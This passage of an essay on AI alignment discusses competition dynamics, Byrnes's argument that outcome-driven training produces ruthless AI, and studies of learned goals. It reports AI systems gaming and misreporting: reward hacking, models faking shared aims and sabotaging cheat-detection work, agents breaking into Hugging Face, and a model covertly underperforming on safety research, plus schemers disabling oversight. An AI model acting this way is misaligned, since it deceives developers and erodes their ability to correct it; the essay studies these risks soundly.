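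Each farmer gains by switching off her own filter, but they would all be much better off if a rule forced everyone to filter. Carlsmith calls such cases negative-sum and considers them the easier problem, because nobody wants the bad result. Competitors who can make binding commitments can avoid an arms race or a wasteful rush for the stars. Hanson gives an early example in *The past and future of good and evil*, where he argues that human norms first served to suppress the violent competition that had kept primate groups small.

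Cooperation can also be an advantage without a rule to enforce it. In Alexander's fable *The Goddess of Everything Else*, single cells stop fighting and join into bodies, which multiply far more than the cells that stay single.

Carlsmith criticises *Meditations on Moloch* for not separating negative-sum competition from competition with something like a locust. The fish farmers can reach an agreement because they all prefer clean water. A locust likes burning galaxies and building weapons, so it gains nothing from an agreement to stop. Others can only prevent it from arising or restrain it by force. Bostrom thought this might take a "singleton", a single authority at the highest level that could set the terms of competition for everyone. It could do this without abolishing competition. For example, if altruists grow 1% more slowly than their rivals, a 1% levy on the rivals in each generation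 would keep the two groups level. But a singleton could do enormous harm if the wrong people or systems controlled it.

The alliance would also have to act while it was still strong enough. If it begins with 99 times the locusts' resources and grows 1% more slowly than they do, they will catch up in about 457 generations. That is more than 11,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years, but only about fifteen months if it lasts a day, as it might for software.

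## Whether training for results produces ruthless AI systems

An AI system could become ruthless without having any rivals, simply because its developers trained it to get results. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks we should expect this. Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, argues with an imaginary optimist about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. By a ruthless sociopath he means something that will lie, cheat and steal whenever this helps it, and doesn't care whether anyone lives or dies. His argument runs roughly as follows:

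1. An AI that can invent new sciences or build companies by itself doesn't do so by chance. Something must explain how it finds the right actions.
2. Only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI wants certain outcomes and searches for actions that bring them about, or it has learned to do what skilled people would do.
3. Search for outcomes is ruthless by default. Imitation isn't, because most of the people it copies aren't ruthless.
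4. Imitation can't take an AI far beyond what people already know, so superintelligence needs search.
5. So superintelligence will be ruthless, unless somebody invents a way to prevent it.

Byrnes's third premise is about how the finished system chooses its actions, and it would apply equally to a planning program that somebody wrote by hand, so he is not making the Beethoven error. Training matters because developers reward results, and systems that search for ways to get results tend to get them.

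### Search and imitation

Byrnes cites two sources of evidence that search is ruthless by default: the experience of people who built AI agents before language models became dominant, and a 2020 DeepMind article on agents that followed their instructions literally but not as intended. In one case, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it. It probably didn't plan this, since training could have found the trick by trial and error. The case is therefore good evidence that rewarding results leads to unwelcome surprises, but weaker evidence about systems that do their own searching.

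Byrnes thinks that search makes mild goals extreme. "It's good if the human is happy" becomes a reason to drug the human, and "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". But search guarantees only persistence in pursuing an objective. Anything the objective leaves out has no influence on the result, and if the objective gave people's wishes enough weight, search would work towards those wishes just as persistently. Byrnes accepts this in principle but objects that nobody knows how to write such an objective without loopholes.

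An invented example shows how search differs from imitation, and how rewarding results can turn one into something like the other. An AI sells used cars and can describe a car honestly, hide a fault or forge the service record. The developer starts with a model that copies human sellers. In each round, she collects its sales pitches, keeps those that led to a sale and retrains the model to write pitches in the same proportions:

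| | Chance of a sale | Human sellers who do it | Model after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Describe the car honestly** | 30% | 80% | 18% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| **Hide a fault** | 50% | 15% | 45% | 32% | 7% |
| **Forge the record** | 60% | 5% | 37% | 67% | 93% |

A system that searched for the best way to sell would forge the record on the first day. The imitator never searches, yet it goes from being honest four times in five to forging nearly every time. The criterion caused this change, and a better criterion could prevent it. If inspections cancelled half of the forged sales and most of the sales with hidden faults, honesty would do at least as well as forging records or hiding faults.

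### What Byrnes's readers objected to

Several readers objected to the third premise because most people aren't ruthless, even though they search for ways to get what they want. Byrnes replies that evolution specifically selected for social instincts in people, and that programmers would have to do something similar for AI systems.

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes credits an instinct he calls Approval Reward. Our brain rewards us when someone we are with seems pleased with us, and eventually when we only imagine their approval. Because this reward responds to thoughts as well as visible behaviour, people take pride in following rules even when nobody is watching. A robot whose owner rewarded it whenever she noticed it following a rule would instead learn to want her to notice. He says programmers don't yet know how to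 build Approval Reward into an AI. His account of the brain is a hypothesis, but the difference between rewarding good behaviour and rewarding good intentions doesn't depend on it.

One reader thought this made kindness too mysterious. Selection favoured people who seemed to be good allies, and the easiest way to seem like one was to be one. Someone who pretended to care about his friends and exploited them when he could would soon lose most of them. Developers can watch an AI more closely than friends watch each other, because they can see everything it does, examine its internal workings and rerun situations with small changes.

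Byrnes answers that keeping two stories straight is easy, as when people discuss a television show's plot and then its actors. He thinks lying tires most people because they care about the person they are lying to. He also argues that retraining a scheming AI from scratch would produce another schemer, and that training it until the signs of scheming disappeared might only teach it to hide them. The argument about hiding is strong, but the one about retraining from scratch assumes that training reliably produces schemers, which the reader disputes.

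Other readers questioned the fourth premise. Language models first learn by imitation, during pretraining, but developers now add more and more reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earned a reward. These readers asked why a model couldn't go beyond human knowledge this way and keep the decent character it had copied. Byrnes responds with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a box with a virtual world for thousands of years. People in that position invented language, science and industry with no outside help. He thinks today's kind of model would fail, because it can imitate someone who knows a subject but hasn't learned how people come to understand a subject that nobody knows yet. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he adds that if a setup with continual retraining did work, its learning would come from the retraining program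 and not from imitation.

The models in the box would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. If each idea builds on the one before and 1% contain an unnoticed mistake, the chance that a chain of 500 ideas is sound is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. So something has to test the ideas against results, and Byrnes argues that enough training on results dilutes away the niceness the models copied from people.

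A reader suggested including lessons in good character throughout, which might help because the original human text makes up a shrinking share of the training data. Suppose each century in the box adds half as much data as the models started with. After 100 centuries, the original text is one part in 51, or about 2% of the total. If 5% of each century's data teaches good character, that share doesn't shrink, though it doesn't determine how much the lessons influence behaviour. Byrnes answers that such lessons work only while the model still understands words like "honest" as people use them, which is less certain the further it drifts from human text. A fixed judge of good character would avoid the drift, but he expects a capable system to learn how to fool it.

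He doesn't think the problem is hopeless. He says there is probably a way to combine great ability with kindness, since people come close to having both.

### What the proofs of 2026 change

The fourth premise looked safer when Byrnes published it in February 2026 than it did by August. *The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto, 2026) reports that in January the mathematician Daniel Litt judged AI able to solve problems at about contest level. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, 2026) reports that by August a later OpenAI model had solved, for under $2,000 each, ten problems on which nobody had made progress for at least a decade.

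The results then came much faster. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers with more than 372 full or partial proofs of open problems. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) reports about three hours of computing time per proof. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a program that checks proofs. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that an attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages.

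These systems went far beyond the human proofs in their training data. If they did so through imitation, the fourth premise is false. If they did so mostly through reinforcement learning or search, the premise could still be true, but Byrnes was wrong that language models owe their abilities almost entirely to imitation. A chapter heading in Shapira's March interview with him, *AI Genius Returns To Warn Of "Ruthless Sociopathic AI"*, still describes the later stages of training as a "thin layer".

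It is hard to tell which of these is right from the proofs alone. Suppose a proof takes 3,000 steps and a model fresh from pretraining picks a good step nine times out of ten:

chance of writing the whole proof in one go: 0.9³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹³⁷

attempts needed if something confirms each good step: 3,000 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 3,333

With a good enough check, a modest model can reach a result that it would never reach without one. Real proofs are much harder to find than this, because Lean confirms only that a step is valid, not that it brings the proof closer to completion. But Lean does provide the test against results that Byrnes said the models in the box would need.

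Byrnes had told a reader what would make him doubt his view. He would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, trained a model only on verified results, and the model wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused if a model's reasoning had become unrecognisable as any language and it still wasn't ruthless. He would only "maybe" be confused if models found solutions that were astronomically unlikely before reinforcement learning, even with the cleverest sampling. The proofs bear mainly on the last test, but the arithmetic shows why they don't clearly meet it.

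An optimist can conclude that systems built on language models can make first-rate discoveries without a new and more ruthless kind of AI. Byrnes can reply that he allowed for this, since he argued that if language models do get far beyond human data, they will do it by searching for results, and that the danger comes with the search. He can also say that people posed these problems and ran the systems, which is very different from an AI building new sciences for centuries in a sealed box. These discoveries don't show whether search makes a system ruthless, because a proof checker leaves little room for ruthlessness. Lying to the checker doesn't work, and even a very determined search for a theorem harms nobody.

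### Models tuned to please an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when developers tune language models to win over an audience, which is easier to fool than a proof checker. They used two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and gave them three jobs: selling products, writing campaign statements for politicians and posting about the news. For each job, a model wrote two versions of a message about a real product, candidate or news story. Another AI model played 20 members of the audience, who each chose between the two versions. The researchers then trained the first model on the version most of them preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

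They tested the tuned models on 1,024 new items for each job. A further AI model looked for misconduct, and human raters checked its accuracy. These are the results for the second method, with the models' gain in head-to-head contests against their untuned selves:

| | Qwen: gain in wins | Qwen: misconduct before and after | Llama: gain in wins | Llama: misconduct before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
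| **Sales: misrepresenting the product** | 0.5 points | 0.9% → 1.3% | 5.9 points | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| **Elections: disinformation** | 3.0 points | 5.7% → 7.2% | 4.9 points | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| **Elections: populist rhetoric** | 3.0 points | 26.7% → 29.9% | 4.9 points | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| **News posts: disinformation** | 7.5 points | 1.7% → 4.8% | 2.4 points | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| **News posts: encouraging harmful behaviour** | 7.5 points | 1.6% → 1.9% | 2.4 points | 1.0% → 1.4% |

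Misconduct rose in nine of the ten comparisons, even though the instructions told the models to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, the tuned model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. In a news post, it changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Real people also preferred the tuned Llama's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons.

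The study's best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, refers to Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of news posts. Most of the other changes are two percentage points or less, and Llama's news posts became both more accurate and more popular. Some results also fit poorly with the idea that models trade honesty for success. Under the first method, Qwen's rate of misrepresentation in sales rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, while its win rate rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Training on randomly chosen pitches would show how much of the increase comes from competition and how much from any further training on a model's own writing.

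Rewarding popularity can make a model somewhat less honest, but it doesn't always, and the models were still mostly honest after one round of training. They may not have had any wish to deceive, since a habit of adding impressive details would be enough to produce the silicone case.

### Training objectives and learned goals

Well before these experiments, researchers had worried that a system might pursue something other than what its training rewarded. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the standard account. It calls a system an optimizer only if the system searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on some objective. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching.

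Most trained networks may not be optimizers themselves. But training could also produce a network that runs its own search, which "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls a mesa-optimizer. Such a network would choose between actions using its own objective, which may differ from the one that training uses to choose between networks. Programmers write only the training objective. Getting the network's objective to match it is the problem of "inner alignment", and getting the training objective to match what the programmers want is "outer alignment".

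Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to navigate mazes and is rewarded for reaching a door. All the doors in training happen to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and red furniture, the agent might go to the doors or, just as skilfully, to the furniture. They compare this to humans, whom natural selection favoured for reproductive success but who sometimes decide not to have children. They warn that the comparison won't hold up under close scrutiny and offer it mainly as an illustration, though to some extent also as proof that a system can pursue something other than what it was selected for.

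In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alexander Turner (2022) argues that a system trained by reinforcement learning need not want reward. Many researchers had assumed that it would, and that it might seize control of whatever produces the reward. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever was going on in the robot when it did so, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot has never acted in order to get the button pressed, there is no such motive for the reward to strengthen. Turner adds that selecting for something doesn't guarantee a product that pursues it, as natural selection shows.

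In a later defence on his website TurnTrout, Turner argues that a model can reward hack, or score well by a route its designers didn't intend, without having the reward signal itself as its goal. The rise of reward hacking had seemed to refute his view. But a model that writes the expected answers into its program, so that it passes the tests without doing the calculation, has found a bad way to complete the task and needn't be pursuing reward. In an Anthropic experiment that gradually led a model towards rewriting its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

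Turner has withdrawn one of his arguments, though. He had assumed that a system wouldn't know about reward early in training, so getting reward was very unlikely to become one of its main goals. But before reinforcement learning begins, language models are trained on text about reward, including claims that clever AIs try to get it. He now thinks it more likely than he did in 2022 that a model will come to want reward, but he still doesn't expect ordinary training alone to cause this.

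### When a failed inference is no comfort

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn that it could be dangerous if AI systems don't end up wanting what training rewards. Natural selection rewarded reproduction but produced creatures that eat ice cream and use contraceptives, which nobody could have predicted from that criterion. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to produce equally strange desires. If a superintelligence pursued such desires with all its ability, they argue, it would have no reason to leave people alive.

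In a forum discussion of this argument, Byrnes adds that the product of an optimisation process can fully understand what the process rewarded, and know that the process made it, yet still not want what was rewarded. People are the only example he knows of. So developers can't count on an AI adopting their objective once it is clever enough to work out what that objective was.

However, an unpredictable goal isn't necessarily a ruthless one. Affection for children and friends is also an unintended product of natural selection. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that strange goals lead to disaster needs the further premise that nearly all the goals training might produce leave people out. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* gives a reason to doubt this. Unlike natural selection, the training of language models starts with a huge amount of human writing, so the models have concepts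 such as honesty and helpfulness before anyone begins to reward them. A system can understand honesty without caring about it, but concepts it already has are more likely to become part of its goals.

### Motives that earn the same reward

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a more systematic way to reason from training to motives in 2025. In their "behavioral selection model", one asks which patterns of thought inside an AI would lead to actions that cause training to keep those same patterns. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three kinds of motive that would do well:

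| | What the AI wants | What it might do after training |
|---|---|---|
| **Fitness-seeker** | A high score, or whatever else leads training to keep it | Find new and inventive ways to get high scores, perhaps by manipulating people |
| **Schemer** | Some long-term goal, for which it first has to get through training | Disable oversight, influence later models or try to take power |
| **Kludge** | A mixture of narrow things that happened to earn reward, such as pleasing users | Carry on with its old tricks, and probably cope badly with plans unlike any in training |

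At their best, all three kinds of model behave identically during training, and all three would cheat on a test that rewarded cheating. Developers who see a model cheat therefore can't tell which kind they have, just as you can't tell from full marks how a pupil got them. They should worry much more about a schemer than a kludge, though, because a schemer might be planning to take power.

The model narrows down the possible motives but doesn't estimate how common each one is. It omits an obvious motive, a sincere desire to help, which would also do well wherever training rewarded helping. The follow-up post acknowledges that it leaves out how an AI's motives change when the AI reflects on them, which may matter more than selection. It also predicts that AI systems will influence one another's motives after training, as human cultures do.

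In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported that the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. That motive fits a fitness-seeker or a kludge better than a schemer, although the computers they broke into were compromised either way.

### When cheating spreads

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic published the most direct test of whether rewarding one kind of bad behaviour affects a model's wider character. They gave a model fresh from pretraining documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where they knew it could cheat. One way to cheat was to make the program stop early and report success before any test had run.

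The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on software for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, its private reasoning showed in about half of its answers that it was only pretending to share its developers' aims. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it acted as an agent.

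The researchers then repeated the training with a small change to the instructions, telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its other misconduct fell by 75–90%.

Both versions rewarded the same behaviour by the same criterion, but the cheating broke a rule in only one of them. The likely explanation is that the model had learned from human writing that people who cheat tend to be untrustworthy in other ways, so rewarding forbidden cheating also strengthened those other traits. If so, nobody could have predicted the result from the reward alone, and the human text that Byrnes sees as a source of niceness can also be a source of untrustworthy traits. The researchers taught the model the tricks and chose tasks where the tricks would work, so we can't infer from their figures how often this happens in ordinary training.

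An AI system can also behave badly without lacking scruples. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra covertly did worse work on some safety research. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and 16% when it was framed as making AI more capable. OpenAI said the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks. A ruthless system would have had no such doubts, but it would have deceived its developers in much the same way.
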